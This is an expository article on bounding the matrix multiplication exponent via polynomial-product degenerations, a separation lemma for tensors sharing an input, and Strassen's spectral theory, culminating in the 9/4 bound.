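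When a or b is 1, P_{a,b} is a matrix product. If f is a single number, then fg is a number times a vector, so P_{1,b} is ⟨1,1,b⟩. Similarly, if g is a single number, P_{a,1} is ⟨a,1,1⟩. When a and b are both at least 2, P_{a,b} is not a matrix product, and the construction has to break it down until only products with a = 1 or b = 1 remain.

### Products with a common factor

The pieces this process produces all multiply the same polynomial f, so they form a partial direct sum, in which they share the first leg but have separate second and third legs.

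Sharing the first input does no harm when the summands are copies of one tensor T. The tensor ⟨1,1,r⟩ multiplies one number by r others, so T ⊗ ⟨1,1,r⟩ applies T to one first input and r different second inputs. This is the partial direct sum of r copies of T. If T is a matrix product, the copies merge into a larger matrix product, whereas a direct sum would leave r separate products. For instance, r copies of ⟨a,1,1⟩ with a shared first input multiply the same column of a numbers by r different numbers, which is the single matrix product ⟨a,1,r⟩.

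The copies must agree on the first leg, though, which all the summands share. Doğan and colleagues warn that one cannot simply replace a summand with an isomorphic tensor, because the isomorphism may rearrange that leg. This problem arose with Xy and Xᵀy′ in the square of Strassen's tensor.

A degeneration that leaves the first leg unchanged avoids this problem, because one can apply it to some summands of a partial direct sum without changing the rest. Both decompositions in the 9/4 proof are of this type, so they can be applied one after another in long chains.

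### Splitting off a sub-problem

Both decompositions come from one general device, which Amanov and colleagues trace to a 1987 proposition of Strassen. Take any bilinear problem with a first input f, a second input v from a space V, and a result in a space W. Suppose that V has a subspace V₀ and W has a subspace W₀ such that every v in V₀ gives a result in W₀, whatever f is. Two smaller problems then exist:

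- The sub-problem accepts only inputs v from V₀ and returns results in W₀.
- The quotient problem treats two inputs as equal if they differ by an element of V₀, and two results as equal if they differ by an element of W₀. This makes sense because changing v by an element of V₀ changes the result only by an element of W₀.

The original problem degenerates to the partial direct sum of these two. To see why, split V into V₀ and a complement V₁, and W into W₀ and a complement W₁. Multiply every input from V₁ by ε and every output in W₁ by 1/ε. The four parts of the problem acquire these factors:

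| | Output in W₀ | Output in W₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Input from V₀ | 1 | 1/ε, but this part is zero |
| Input from V₁ | ε | ε · 1/ε = 1 |

The upper right part is zero because, by the assumption on V₀ and W₀, inputs from V₀ contribute nothing to W₁. Its factor 1/ε therefore causes no divergence as ε goes to 0. The lower left part vanishes in the limit, leaving the sub-problem in the upper left and the quotient in the lower right. These two share f, which the scaling leaves unchanged, but otherwise use separate inputs and outputs.

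### Two equal products into a longer and a shorter one

The first decomposition, the concavity degeneration, is

P_{a,b} ⊕₁ P_{a,b} ⊵ P_{a,b−1} ⊕₁ P_{a,b+1}, for b at least 2.

In other words, an algorithm that multiplies f by two polynomials with b coefficients each can also multiply f by one polynomial with b − 1 coefficients and another with b + 1.

Doğan and colleagues prove it by combining the polynomials g₀ and g₁ into one polynomial in two variables, G(x, y) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)y. Multiplying G by f(x) gives f·g₀ + f·g₁·y, so the products f·g₀ and f·g₁ are the coefficients of 1 and y. The space V of all such G has dimension 2b.

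For the sub-problem, V₀ consists of the elements of V of the form (x − y)h, where h(x) is a polynomial with b − 1 coefficients. Multiplying by f gives f·(x − y)h = (x − y)·fh, which is also a multiple of x − y, so the condition on V₀ and W₀ holds. Apart from the fixed factor x − y, the sub-problem is to multiply f by h, which is P_{a,b−1}.

Setting y = x gives the map G ↦ G(x, x) = g₀(x) + x·g₁(x), which is zero exactly on the multiples of x − y, so two elements of V are equal in the quotient when they have the same image. The possible images are all the polynomials in x with b + 1 coefficients. Substituting y = x commutes with multiplying by f(x), so the quotient problem is to multiply f by a polynomial with b + 1 coefficients, which is P_{a,b+1}. The dimensions of the subspace and the quotient add up to the dimension of V, since (b − 1) + (b + 1) = 2b.

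The recipe is short enough to write out in full. Let h have b − 1 coefficients, and let k = k₀ + k₁x + … + k_b x^b have b + 1. To obtain fh and fk from two products with b coefficients each, choose

```
g₀ =  xh + ε(k₀ + k₁x + … + k_{b−1}x^(b−1))
g₁ =  −h + ε k_b x^(b−1)
```

and compute f·g₀ and f·g₁. The terms with h cancel in g₀ + x·g₁, which leaves εk, and so

```
(f·g₀ + x·f·g₁) / ε  =  fk
−f·g₁                =  fh − ε k_b x^(b−1) f
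```

The longer product is exact for every nonzero ε, while the shorter one has an error that vanishes as ε goes to 0.

The name comes from an inequality for F(b), any measure of how much P_{a,b} is worth. If worth were additive when products share f, the degeneration would give 2F(b) ≥ F(b − 1) + F(b + 1), which defines a concave function on the integers. Worth is not quite additive, and the separation step gives the correct inequality.

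According to Xie, the decomposition in the original manuscript comes from the Clebsch–Gordan rule of representation theory. Two-by-two matrices of determinant 1 act on polynomials by linear substitution, once a second variable is added to make all terms the same degree. Over the complex numbers, the pairs of polynomials with b coefficients split into two independent pieces, of dimensions b + 1 and b − 1. Amanov and colleagues give a proof along these lines and point out that the splitting can fail in positive characteristic. In characteristic 2 it already fails for b = 2. The two-variable argument has no such exception, because the degeneration requires only the subspace and the quotient, which exist over every field.

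This step also differs from the laser method, which only zeroes or scales groups of variables in a fixed basis. The subspace V₀ consists of the pairs (xh, −h), which mix the coefficients of g₀ with those of g₁. Selecting individual coefficients therefore cannot produce V₀, and the scaling by ε works only after a change of basis.

Both groups generalise the step. Amanov and colleagues allow unequal lengths: products of lengths b and c, with b at least c, can become products of lengths b + d and c − d for any d smaller than c. Repeating this spreads the lengths of any number of products further apart while keeping their total fixed. Doğan and colleagues start from p + 1 copies and let G have degree up to p in y. The same two maps then give

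P_{a,b} ⊗ ⟨1,1,p+1⟩ ⊵ (P_{a,b−1} ⊗ ⟨1,1,p⟩) ⊕₁ P_{a,b+p}.

Here p of the products each give up one coefficient, and the last product gains all p of them.

### One long product into three short ones

Concavity alone is not enough, because it shortens one product only by lengthening another, and the short products it yields are all of type ⟨a,1,1⟩. The second decomposition shortens the long products and introduces a different kind of matrix product.

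An elementary trick already gets two products out of one. To multiply f by g₁ and g₂, with b coefficients each, put g₁ in the lowest b positions of a long polynomial and g₂ in the highest b positions, with a − 1 zeros between them. Multiplying by f spreads g₁ upwards by a − 1 places, so with this gap the two results do not overlap. The zeros are wasted inputs. The tripling degeneration widens the gap slightly and fits a third product into it:

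P_{a,a+b+c+d−1} ⊵ P_{a,b} ⊕₁ (23)·P_{a,c} ⊕₁ P_{a,d},

where (23) means that the second and third legs change places.

The smallest case has a = 2 and b = c = d = 1. Take (f₀ + f₁x)(g₀ + g₁x + g₂x² + g₃x³), which is P_{2,4}. Its five output coefficients are

```
1:    f₀g₀
x:    f₁g₀ + f₀g₁
x²:   f₁g₁ + f₀g₂
x³:   f₁g₂ + f₀g₃
x⁴:   f₁g₃
```

Now multiply the inputs g₁ and g₂ by ε, and the x² output by 1/ε:

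```
1:    f₀g₀
x:    f₁g₀ + ε f₀g₁
x²:   f₁g₁ + f₀g₂
x³:   f₀g₃ + ε f₁g₂
x⁴:   f₁g₃
```

As ε goes to 0, the first two outputs become f·g₀ and the last two become f·g₃. The ε on the inputs cancels the 1/ε on the middle output, leaving the inner product f₀g₂ + f₁g₁. These outputs contain six scalar products, but five multiplications compute them in the limit because P_{2,4} has border rank 5. Together, f·g₀ and f·g₃ give all products of f₀ and f₁ with g₀ and g₃, so the result is ⟨2,1,2⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,2,1⟩.

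Schönhage's construction also yields a two-by-two table with five multiplications, but the only other thing it yields is a single scalar product, which is independent of the table. The inner product obtained from P_{2,4} is twice as long but shares f with the table. Which construction is better depends on how much is lost in removing this overlap.

In the general case, divide the coefficients of g into three consecutive windows of b, a + c − 1 and d coefficients, and the coefficients of fg into windows of a + b − 1, c and a + d − 1. Multiplication by f moves a coefficient up by at most a − 1 places. The lowest window of g therefore reaches only the lowest outputs, and the highest window reaches only the highest outputs. The middle window reaches all three. Multiply the middle inputs by ε and the middle outputs by 1/ε:

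| | Lowest outputs | Middle outputs | Highest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest window of g | P_{a,b} | 0 | 0 |
| Middle window of g | vanishes, factor ε | (23)·P_{a,c} | vanishes, factor ε |
| Highest window of g | 0 | 0 | P_{a,d} |

This step uses the sub-problem and quotient technique again. The lowest and highest windows together form V₀, and the middle window represents the quotient. Because the windows consist of single coefficients, the step needs no change of basis and resembles the scaling in Strassen's original laser method.

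The exchange of legs comes from the middle block. Each of its c outputs is an inner product of the a coefficients of f with a window of a consecutive coefficients of g, and the window shifts by one place from each output to the next. For a fixed f, the block maps a + c − 1 inputs to c outputs, while ordinary multiplication by f maps c inputs to a + c − 1 outputs. The block's matrix is the transpose of the matrix for ordinary multiplication, once the block's inputs and outputs are listed in reverse order. For c = 1, the block is a single inner product, ⟨1,a,1⟩.

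As explained above, the reversal must not change f. Doğan and colleagues reverse only the second and third legs. Li instead reverses the coefficients of f, which, taken literally, would change the other two products. This slip is harmless because reversing all three legs of a polynomial product leaves the tensor unchanged, so reversing the first leg has the same effect as reversing the other two.

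The middle product adds only its own length c to the number of coefficients, because the gap means that two ordinary products of lengths b and d already need a + b + d − 1. The pattern can continue along a longer polynomial, with ordinary and exchanged products alternating and each filling the gap between its neighbours. Amanov and colleagues determine the shortest polynomial that holds any given collection of ordinary and exchanged products. The tripling degeneration achieves this minimum length for two ordinary products and one exchanged one, but it discards the a(a − 1) individual products fᵢgⱼ in the two vanishing blocks. Concavity discards none in total, since the arrays contain 2ab ones both before and after.

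With all four parameters equal to a, one copy of P_{a,4a−1} gives three products of length a. OpenAI's manuscript combines both decompositions with the inequalities it derives from them, while the later papers state the decompositions separately. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* bases its explicit algorithm on a generalisation of the step that gives three products from one copy.

### Chaining the two on four copies of P_{2,2}

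Amanov and colleagues use four products to show how the two decompositions work together. Each product in the table multiplies the same polynomial, f = f₀ + f₁x, by a polynomial that also has two coefficients.

| Step | Products after the step |
|---|---|
| Start | P_{2,2}, P_{2,2}, P_{2,2}, P_{2,2} |
| Concavity on each of two pairs | P_{2,1}, P_{2,3}, P_{2,3}, P_{2,1} |
| Concavity on the two P_{2,3} | P_{2,1}, P_{2,2}, P_{2,4}, P_{2,1} |
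| Tripling on P_{2,4} | P_{2,1}, P_{2,2}, P_{2,1}, (23)·P_{2,1}, P_{2,1}, P_{2,1} |

The last row contains four copies of P_{2,1} = ⟨2,1,1⟩, which merge into ⟨2,1,4⟩. The exchanged product is the inner product ⟨1,2,1⟩, and one P_{2,2} is left over. Altogether,

P_{2,2} ⊗ ⟨1,1,4⟩ ⊵ ⟨2,1,4⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,2,1⟩ ⊕₁ P_{2,2}.

The leftover P_{2,2} can be used in the next round. The first round therefore needs four fresh copies, and each later round needs only three. After k rounds, 3k + 1 copies have become ⟨2,1,4k⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,2,k⟩ plus one unused P_{2,2}. Reusing the leftover lowers the average number of copies needed for five small matrix products from four to 3 + 1/k, which is close to three for large k.

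The number of copies matters because each one adds multiplications, even though they all share f. Evaluation replaces each P_{2,2} by three scalar multiplications. For n copies with the same f, this gives three products of a number with a vector of length n, which are themselves matrix products. The chain makes progress only if it produces more matrix multiplication than it uses, which it does. Once the separation step handles the shared f, the chain gives a bound on ω just under 2.74, compared with 2.695 from P_{2,4} alone.

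The version of concavity that starts from p + 1 copies gives the same yield with no leftover. For a = b = p = 2, it turns three copies of P_{2,2} directly into two copies of P_{2,1} and one P_{2,4}. Tripling the P_{2,4} then gives the same five matrix products as a round of the chain.

The ratio can also be found by following the lengths. Half of the copies of length 2 drop to length 1 and the other half rise to length 3. Of those at length 3, half return to length 2 and half rise to length 4. If the copies that return keep repeating these steps, two thirds of the original number end at length 1 and one third at length 4, where tripling applies.

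Li describes the general chain in similar terms. The aim is to convert P_{a,b+1} into as many copies of P_{a,b} as possible. By concavity, half of the products go to the target length b and half to b + 2. The longer products split again, and some become longer still. This stops at length 3b + a − 1, because a product of that length splits into three of length b, one of them with its legs exchanged. So every copy of P_{a,b+1} yields slightly more than one copy of length b on average, and repeating the procedure for smaller lengths eventually gives matrix products.

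Those matrix products still share f, but in different forms. In ⟨2,1,4k⟩, the coefficients of f form a column that multiplies a row of 4k numbers. In ⟨1,2,k⟩, they form a row that multiplies a matrix with k columns. Products of the same type have merged, but the two types cannot merge.

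## Separating products that share an input

The matrix products at the end of a chain all share the input f, while Schönhage's inequality applies only to independent products.

The difference matters even in the smallest example. Multiplying one number x by two numbers y₁ and y₂ is the partial direct sum ⟨1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1⟩ = ⟨1,1,2⟩, while two unrelated products x₁y₁ and x₂y₂ form the tensor ⟨2⟩. A routine for the first problem cannot solve the second, because it takes only one number as its first input. Nesting doesn't help, since the N-fold version still multiplies 2^N numbers by a single one. Amanov and colleagues conclude that ⟨1,1,2⟩ does not yield ⟨2⟩ even asymptotically.

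Independent products therefore require several copies of the tensor. The obvious way to separate m blocks is to take m copies and use a different block from each, which wastes m − 1 blocks per copy. The 9/4 proof instead combines the copies and can keep more than half of all the blocks.

### The separation lemma

In the version of Doğan and colleagues, the lemma concerns a partial direct sum T = T₁ ⊕₁ … ⊕₁ T_m and any r ≥ 1:

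T ⊗ ⟨m+r−1⟩ ⊵ (T₁ ⊕ … ⊕ T_m) ⊗ ⟨1,1,r⟩.

The left-hand side is m + r − 1 independent copies of T. The right-hand side consists of m independent groups. Group h contains r copies of T_h, all with the same first input, which no other group uses. For r = m, the 2m − 1 copies on the left contain m(2m − 1) blocks, and m² of them remain on the right.

The proof uses a polynomial product as an auxiliary tensor:

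1. P_{m,r} has border rank m + r − 1, so the copies on the left degenerate to T ⊗ P_{m,r}. This is polynomial multiplication with T as the rule for multiplying coefficients. The first polynomial has coefficients x₁, …, x_m, each of which is a first input of T. Block h has its own second polynomial, with coefficients y_{h,1}, …, y_{h,r}. Its k-th output is the sum of the products T_h(xᵢ, y_{h,j}) with i + j − 1 = k.
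2. Multiply each xᵢ by ε^(i²), each y_{h,j} by ε^(h² + 2h(j−1)), and the k-th output of block h by ε^(−2hk).
3. The product T_h(xᵢ, y_{h,j}) then acquires the exponent i² + h² + 2h(j−1) − 2h(i+j−1), which equals (i − h)².
4. As ε goes to 0, only the terms with i = h remain. Block h now computes T_h(x_h, y_{h,j}) for j from 1 to r, each in a separate output. No other block uses x_h, so the m groups are independent.

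Strassen had completed a square in the same way in his laser method. The mixed term −2hi is difficult because no leg has both h and i. The first leg has i, the second has h and j, and the third has h and k. In a polynomial product, however, i = k − j + 1, so hi = h(k + 1) − hj. The h(k + 1) term can go in the third leg and the hj term in the second.

### Four products from three copies

Suppose that T has two blocks and computes xy and x∗z, where ∗ is a second bilinear operation. In Strassen's tensor, for example, x and z are vectors, y is a number, and x∗z is the inner product. The task is to compute four products:

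x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂∗z₁ and x₂∗z₂.

With one product from each copy, this takes four copies of T. The lemma with m = r = 2 needs only three. Form the polynomials

```
X = x₁ + ε x₂ t
Y = y₁ + y₂ t
Z = z₁ + ε² z₂ t
```

and compute XY and X∗Z by evaluation at 0, 1 and infinity. Each point requires one copy of T, which receives the values of X, Y and Z there. Interpolation then gives the coefficients:

```
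        XY                    X∗Z
1:      x₁y₁                  x₁∗z₁
t:      x₁y₂ + ε x₂y₁         ε x₂∗z₁ + ε² x₁∗z₂
t²:     ε x₂y₂                ε³ x₂∗z₂
```

As ε tends to 0, the first two coefficients of XY tend to x₁y₁ and x₁y₂. Dividing the last two coefficients of X∗Z by ε and ε³ respectively gives x₂∗z₁ + ε x₁∗z₂ and x₂∗z₂, which tend to the other two products. The two remaining coefficients are not needed. The exponents are simpler than in the general proof, but the same terms vanish.

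For Strassen's tensor, the products within each pair merge. The first pair multiplies the vector x₁ by two numbers, which is ⟨n,1,2⟩, and the second pair takes the inner products of x₂ with two vectors, which is ⟨1,n,2⟩. These are independent matrix products of volume 2n. Three copies of Strassen's tensor have border rank at most 3(n + 1), so Schönhage's inequality gives

2·(2n)^(ω/3) ≤ 3(n + 1).

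For n = 14, this gives ω < 2.804, slightly better than Strassen's 1969 bound. A longer second polynomial improves the bound further. With n = r = 8, nine copies, each of border rank 9, yield ⟨8,1,8⟩ ⊕ ⟨1,8,8⟩, so 2·64^(ω/3) ≤ 81 and ω < 2.67.

Increasing r further does not lower the bound. More of the blocks survive, but they use the same two first inputs, and r products that share an input contribute less to the bound than r independent ones. Better bounds come from applying the lemma to high powers of T.

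### Roots of unity, points and powers of ε

OpenAI's October manuscript separates M blocks with 5M copies, where the lemma above needs 2M − 1. According to Xie, the original construction multiplies the variables in the copies by different complex roots of unity and adds the results. This acts as a discrete Fourier transform, in which every term cancels unless its labels satisfy

u − v + 2(g − h) = 0.

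The label g identifies the copy of the shared input, h the block, and u and v the positions on the other two legs. The variables are also multiplied by powers of ε with exponents g², hu − h² and −hv. In the terms that do not cancel, these exponents add up to (g − h)². The linear relation between the labels thus plays the same role as i + j − 1 = k in a polynomial product.

The complex numbers contain enough roots of unity for this, but other fields may not. In characteristic p, the only p-th root of unity is 1, because x^p − 1 = (x − 1)^p.

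Three days after the release, in *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication*, Lü replaced the Fourier transform with interpolation. The first input is now a polynomial X(t) with M coefficients. Its values at M distinct points a₁, …, a_M can be chosen freely, so they can serve as M independent inputs. In block h, t is replaced by a_h + εu. As ε goes to 0, X(a_h + εu) tends to X(a_h), so the block uses only the h-th value. This takes M + r − 1 copies, and the field must contain at least that many elements. Since M grows without limit in the rest of the proof, the field must be infinite.

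Amanov and colleagues and Doğan and colleagues removed this last condition with the scaling by squares described above. It also amounts to a substitution. If the first polynomial has coefficients ε^(i²)xᵢ, then substituting t = ε^(−2h)s turns it into

ε^(2h−h²) · Σ ε^((i−h)²) xᵢ s^(i−1).

As ε goes to 0, the term x_h s^(h−1) dominates. Multiplying by a power of s only shifts the coefficients of the second polynomial, so they don't mix. Lü's points a_h are elements of the field, and a finite field has only a limited number of them, but powers of ε exist over every field, including the field with two elements.

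Lü points out that the drop from 5M to 2M − 1 copies does not by itself improve the bound of 9/4. Any fixed multiple of M would be enough for that bound, because taking high powers makes the constant irrelevant.

### The entropy inequality

The N-th power of T is again a partial direct sum. Its blocks correspond to words of N letters, each letter a number from 1 to m. The word h₁h₂…h_N stands for the block T_{h₁} ⊗ T_{h₂} ⊗ … ⊗ T_{h_N}, and all blocks share the first leg of the power. Fix the number of times N_h that each letter h occurs, and set the variables of all other blocks to zero. The number of words left is the multinomial coefficient

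Q = N! / (N₁!·N₂!·…·N_m!).

Applying the separation lemma to these Q blocks with r = Q gives

T^(⊗N) ⊗ ⟨2Q−1⟩ ⊵ ⟨Q⟩ ⊗ B ⊗ ⟨1,1,Q⟩, where B is the tensor product of N₁ copies of T₁, N₂ copies of T₂, and so on.

So 2Q − 1 copies of the power yield Q independent groups, each with Q copies of B that share their first input.

The order of the steps matters. Two words with the same letters stand for isomorphic blocks, but the isomorphism also rearranges the factors on the first leg. While the blocks share that leg, they cannot merge, just as Xy and Xᵀy′ could not merge in the square of Strassen's tensor. After separation, each group has its own first leg, whose factors can be reordered without affecting the other groups. The Q copies inside a group do merge, because they come from the Q coefficients of the second polynomial, not from different words, and so agree on the first leg from the start.

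Turning this into a bound requires a measure of how much matrix multiplication a tensor contains. Doğan and colleagues use a modified form V of Coppersmith and Winograd's value, which the next section defines. With τ = ω/3, it has the following properties:

- V never increases under degeneration.
- V(⟨r⟩ ⊗ T) = r·V(T), so independent copies add.
- V(⟨n,m,p⟩ ⊗ T) = (nmp)^τ·V(T).
- V(S ⊗ T) ≥ V(S)·V(T), and V(T^(⊗N)) = V(T)^N.
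- V(T) is at most the asymptotic rank of T.

Taking the value of both sides of the degeneration gives

(2Q − 1)·V(T)^N ≥ Q · Q^τ · V(T₁)^(N₁) · … · V(T_m)^(N_m).

The factor Q comes from the independent groups, and it cancels the 2Q − 1 on the left up to a factor of 2. The factor Q^τ comes from ⟨1,1,Q⟩ and remains. If the letters occur with frequencies p_h = N_h/N, then Q grows like 2^(N·H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of the frequencies. Taking N-th roots removes the factor of 2 and leaves the entropy inequality:

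log₂ V(T) ≥ τ·H(p) + Σ p_h log₂ V(T_h).

The original manuscript proves this for spectral points instead of the value V. In that version, the coefficient of the entropy is the exponent by which the spectral point of ⟨1,1,n⟩ grows with n, so it can depend on which leg the blocks share. V is symmetric in the three legs, so the single number τ is enough.

The argument also works for tensors with more than three legs. *Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds* (2026) proves an entropy inequality for tensors with k legs whose blocks share all but two legs. The factor of 2 becomes k − 1 and disappears in the same way.

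### Adding volumes

The frequencies are free to choose, and the right-hand side is largest when each p_h is proportional to V(T_h)^(1/τ). With this choice, the entropy inequality becomes

V(T)^(1/τ) ≥ V(T₁)^(1/τ) + … + V(T_m)^(1/τ).

In other words, the value V raised to the power 1/τ is superadditive on partial direct sums. For a matrix product, V^(1/τ) is the volume. If r copies of a product of volume v share an input and merge, the result has volume rv, and the inequality holds with equality. The inequality is mainly useful for products that cannot merge, because it guarantees that matrix products sharing an input have at least the value of a single matrix product with their total volume, whatever their shapes.

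Amanov and colleagues show that such a conversion exists for the products that the two decompositions produce. The two matrix products in ⟨a,1,s⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,a,t⟩ have volumes a·s and a·t. Multiplying the six permuted versions of this pair gives a result that asymptotically contains the square of ⟨c,c,c⟩, where c = a(s + t). Multiplying the six versions of a single matrix product of volume c gives exactly the same square.

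### Why the laser method gets two thirds

The laser method, applied to the same partial direct sum, gives the entropy inequality with 2/3 in place of τ. The two coefficients are equal only if ω = 2. At ω = 9/4, τ is 3/4, so an even choice between two equally valuable blocks multiplies the value by 2^(3/4), about 1.68, compared with 2^(2/3), about 1.59, for the laser method.

The difference comes from the blocks that the laser method discards. With Q words in each of the three permuted versions, the method starts from Q³ blocks, which overlap exactly as the Q³ scalar products in ⟨Q,Q,Q⟩ do, and keeps only about Q² of them. The whole of ⟨Q,Q,Q⟩ is worth Q^ω, which is more than Q² if ω exceeds 2. The contribution per version is the cube root, which is Q^(2/3) for the blocks the laser method keeps and Q^(ω/3) for the whole pattern.

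The laser method cannot keep the whole pattern, because its blocks use the shared variables in different ways. Separation replaces the blocks with copies that all use those variables in the same way. The three permuted versions of the factor ⟨1,1,Q⟩ then multiply to give ⟨Q,Q,Q⟩, which remains intact.

The better coefficient, ω/3, is useful even though the value of ω is unknown. To rule out a candidate value, one assumes that ω equals it and looks for a contradiction. For every candidate above 2, ω/3 gives a stronger inequality than 2/3, so it excludes more candidates.

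### Strassen's tensor again

Strassen's tensor is ⟨n,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,n,1⟩, two matrix products of volume n that share a vector. Its asymptotic rank is n + 1, and by superadditivity its value is at least (2n)^(ω/3). Therefore

n + 1 ≥ (2n)^(ω/3), or ω ≤ 3·log(n + 1) / log(2n).

Cubing gives (2n)^ω ≤ (n + 1)³, where the laser method had 4·n^ω on the left. The resulting bounds on ω are:

| n | With separation | With the laser method |
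|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3774 | 2.7549 |
| 3 | 2.3211 | 2.5237 |
| 4 | 2.3219 | 2.4829 |
| 5 | 2.3345 | 2.4785 |
| 6 | 2.3493 | 2.4844 |

The best bound comes from n = 3, where the inequality is 6^ω ≤ 64 and gives ω < 2.3212. This is lower than every earlier bound obtained from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor with the laser method, including the record of August 2026. Even the tensor for n = 2, which has border rank 3, gives a bound within 0.002 of Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 bound.

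Nearly everything in this calculation was available by the late 1980s. Strassen had the tensor, its border rank and the scaling by squares, and multiplying polynomials by evaluation is older. Xie also traces OpenAI's original separation step to known ingredients: a Fourier transform that Cohn and Umans had used for matrix multiplication, Strassen's degenerations, and the counting of words by letter frequencies. Xie searched the literature and found no earlier work that combined them.

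For the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, the 2014 limit of Ambainis and colleagues had already left room for a gain of this size.

Earlier work had no reason to take so many copies. Coppersmith and Winograd's value measures what one can extract from a high power of a tensor and its permuted versions, with nothing else supplied. Separation needs 2Q − 1 of these powers side by side, and Q grows exponentially with N. Using that many copies to produce a single group would more than cancel the gain. But the output contains Q independent groups, so the method uses fewer than two copies per group. Amanov and colleagues call the auxiliary polynomial product a "partially consumed catalyst", since P_{Q,Q} is supplied at the start and P_{1,Q} remains at the end.

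Doğan and colleagues include this accounting in their definition of value, which allows a conversion to use auxiliary matrix products and then divides out their contribution. Filmus keeps the older definition and cancels the common factor in the limit.

The separation lemma does not apply directly to the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. Its blocks xᵢy₀ and x₀yᵢ contribute to the same output, so they overlap on the third leg, but a partial direct sum allows overlap only on the first. Polynomial products are not partial direct sums either, but the two decompositions turn them into partial direct sums of matrix products.

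Superadditivity also explains the two bounds from short polynomial products. The chain turns about 3k copies of P_{2,2} into matrix products of total volume 10k, so (10/3)^(ω/3) ≤ 3 and ω < 2.74. A single P_{2,4} yields a total volume of 6, so 6^(ω/3) ≤ 5 and ω < 2.695. Both bounds are far worse than the 2.3212 from Strassen's tensor. Polynomial products give a better bound than Strassen's tensor only when both factors are long.

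## How the inequalities give 9/4

Long polynomials allow far too many chains of decompositions to compare by hand. At each step, concavity or tripling can apply to any of the products, and the separation lemma then applies to high powers of the result. OpenAI's proof and the later theoretical versions avoid this search by assigning a number to every tensor, so that each conversion between tensors becomes an inequality between numbers. They then combine the inequalities to bound ω.

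### Spectral points and duality

OpenAI's manuscript takes these numbers from a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, partly, as Li notes, to understand Schönhage's inequality better. Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) survey the theory and its later applications. Its basic object is the spectral point, a function φ from tensors to nonnegative numbers with four properties:

- φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T).
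- φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S)·φ(T).
- φ(⟨1⟩) = 1.
- If S restricts to T, then φ(S) ≥ φ(T).

The last property also holds for degenerations. Together, all the spectral points form the asymptotic spectrum.

The simplest spectral points are the flattening ranks, which are the ranks of the ordinary matrices we get by merging two of the array's three legs. If we merge the second and third legs, ⟨1,1,2⟩ becomes a matrix with a single row, which has rank 1, while ⟨2⟩ becomes a matrix of rank 2. Their N-th powers have ranks 1 and 2^N, so ⟨1,1,2⟩ does not yield ⟨2⟩ even asymptotically, as claimed earlier.

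A spectral point φ assigns a number to each tensor. These numbers add when two unrelated problems are combined and multiply when problems are nested. Converting one tensor into another never increases the number, so S cannot convert to T if φ(S) < φ(T) for even one spectral point φ. Strassen's duality theorem gives the converse. If φ(S) ≥ φ(T) for every spectral point φ, then S converts to T asymptotically, meaning that 2^(o(N)) independent copies of the N-th power of S restrict to the N-th power of T, where o(N) grows more slowly than N. We write this as S ≳ T.

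Duality turns asymptotic rank into a maximum. The tensor ⟨r⟩ is a direct sum of r copies of ⟨1⟩, so φ(⟨r⟩) = r for every φ. By the theorem, ⟨r⟩ ≳ T exactly when r is at least φ(T) for every φ. The asymptotic rank of T is therefore the largest value that any spectral point takes at T, and

ω = max log₂ φ(⟨2,2,2⟩), where the maximum is over all spectral points φ.

Any one spectral point gives a lower bound on ω. For example, all three flattening ranks equal 4 at ⟨2,2,2⟩, which gives the familiar bound ω ≥ 2. An upper bound has to hold for every spectral point. Amanov and colleagues note that researchers have constructed some spectral points explicitly but do not know whether these are all of them. The proof of 9/4 uses only the four defining properties, so it applies to every spectral point, including any not yet found.

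### From a search to a system of inequalities

Each ingredient of the construction gives an inequality for every φ. For example, evaluation gives φ(P_{a,b}) ≤ a + b − 1. The inequality for any combination of ingredients then follows by arithmetic. Two conversions in a row give a chain of two inequalities. The inequalities multiply for nested conversions and add for conversions side by side. If a conversion needs an auxiliary tensor C and returns it at the end, both sides of the inequality contain the factor φ(C), which cancels because it is at least 1 for any nonzero tensor.

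It is then enough to find how large φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) can be when all the inequalities hold, so there is no need to try out combinations.

The drawback is that the duality theorem says that a conversion exists without describing it. Amanov and colleagues condense the whole proof into one line. For every a,

⟨(2a−1)^18⟩ ⊵ (product of the six versions of P_{a,a})^(⊗3) ≳ ⟨a⁸,a⁸,a⁸⟩,

where the six versions come from permuting the legs. The first conversion is explicit. It computes 18 nested polynomial products by evaluation, each at 2a − 1 points. The second conversion extracts a matrix product of size a⁸ from them, and only duality guarantees it. Comparing the two ends gives a^(8ω) ≤ (2a − 1)^18, or

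ω ≤ (9/4)·log(2a − 1) / log a,

which tends to 9/4 as a grows. Nothing in this argument determines which coefficients to combine, how high a power to take, or in what order to apply concavity and tripling.

### The fractional symmetrised value

Doğan and colleagues replace spectral points with a form of Coppersmith and Winograd's value. They first symmetrise a tensor T by taking the tensor product of its six versions. This turns every matrix product of volume v into ⟨v²,v²,v²⟩.

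Now take the N-th power of the symmetrised T, add c independent copies of an auxiliary matrix product ⟨d,d,d⟩ as a further factor, and suppose that all this degenerates to a independent copies of ⟨b,b,b⟩. Count each square product of size b as b^(3τ), which is its volume to the power τ. The output then counts as a·b^(3τ) and the auxiliary input as c·d^(3τ). Since the N-th power contains 6N versions of T, the yield per version is

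(a·b^(3τ) / (c·d^(3τ)))^(1/(6N)).

The fractional symmetrised value V_τ(T) is the supremum of this number over all such conversions.

This definition works only if converting between matrix products and scalar multiplications cannot increase the total count. If 3τ is larger than ω, about n^ω scalar multiplications, each counted as 1, produce one ⟨n,n,n⟩, which counts as n^(3τ). The ratio grows without limit as n grows, so every nonzero tensor has infinite value. If 3τ is smaller than 2, the reverse conversion increases the count, because Strassen's scaling turns ⟨n,n,n⟩ into at least 3n²/4 independent scalar multiplications, which is more than n^(3τ) when n is large. Doğan and colleagues show that the value is finite for every τ between 2/3 and ω/3.

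In that range, V_τ(⟨r⟩) = r. If r multiplications compute the N-th power of T, then ⟨r⟩ restricts to that power, so V_τ(T)^N ≤ r. Taking N-th roots shows that V_τ(T) is at most the asymptotic rank of T.

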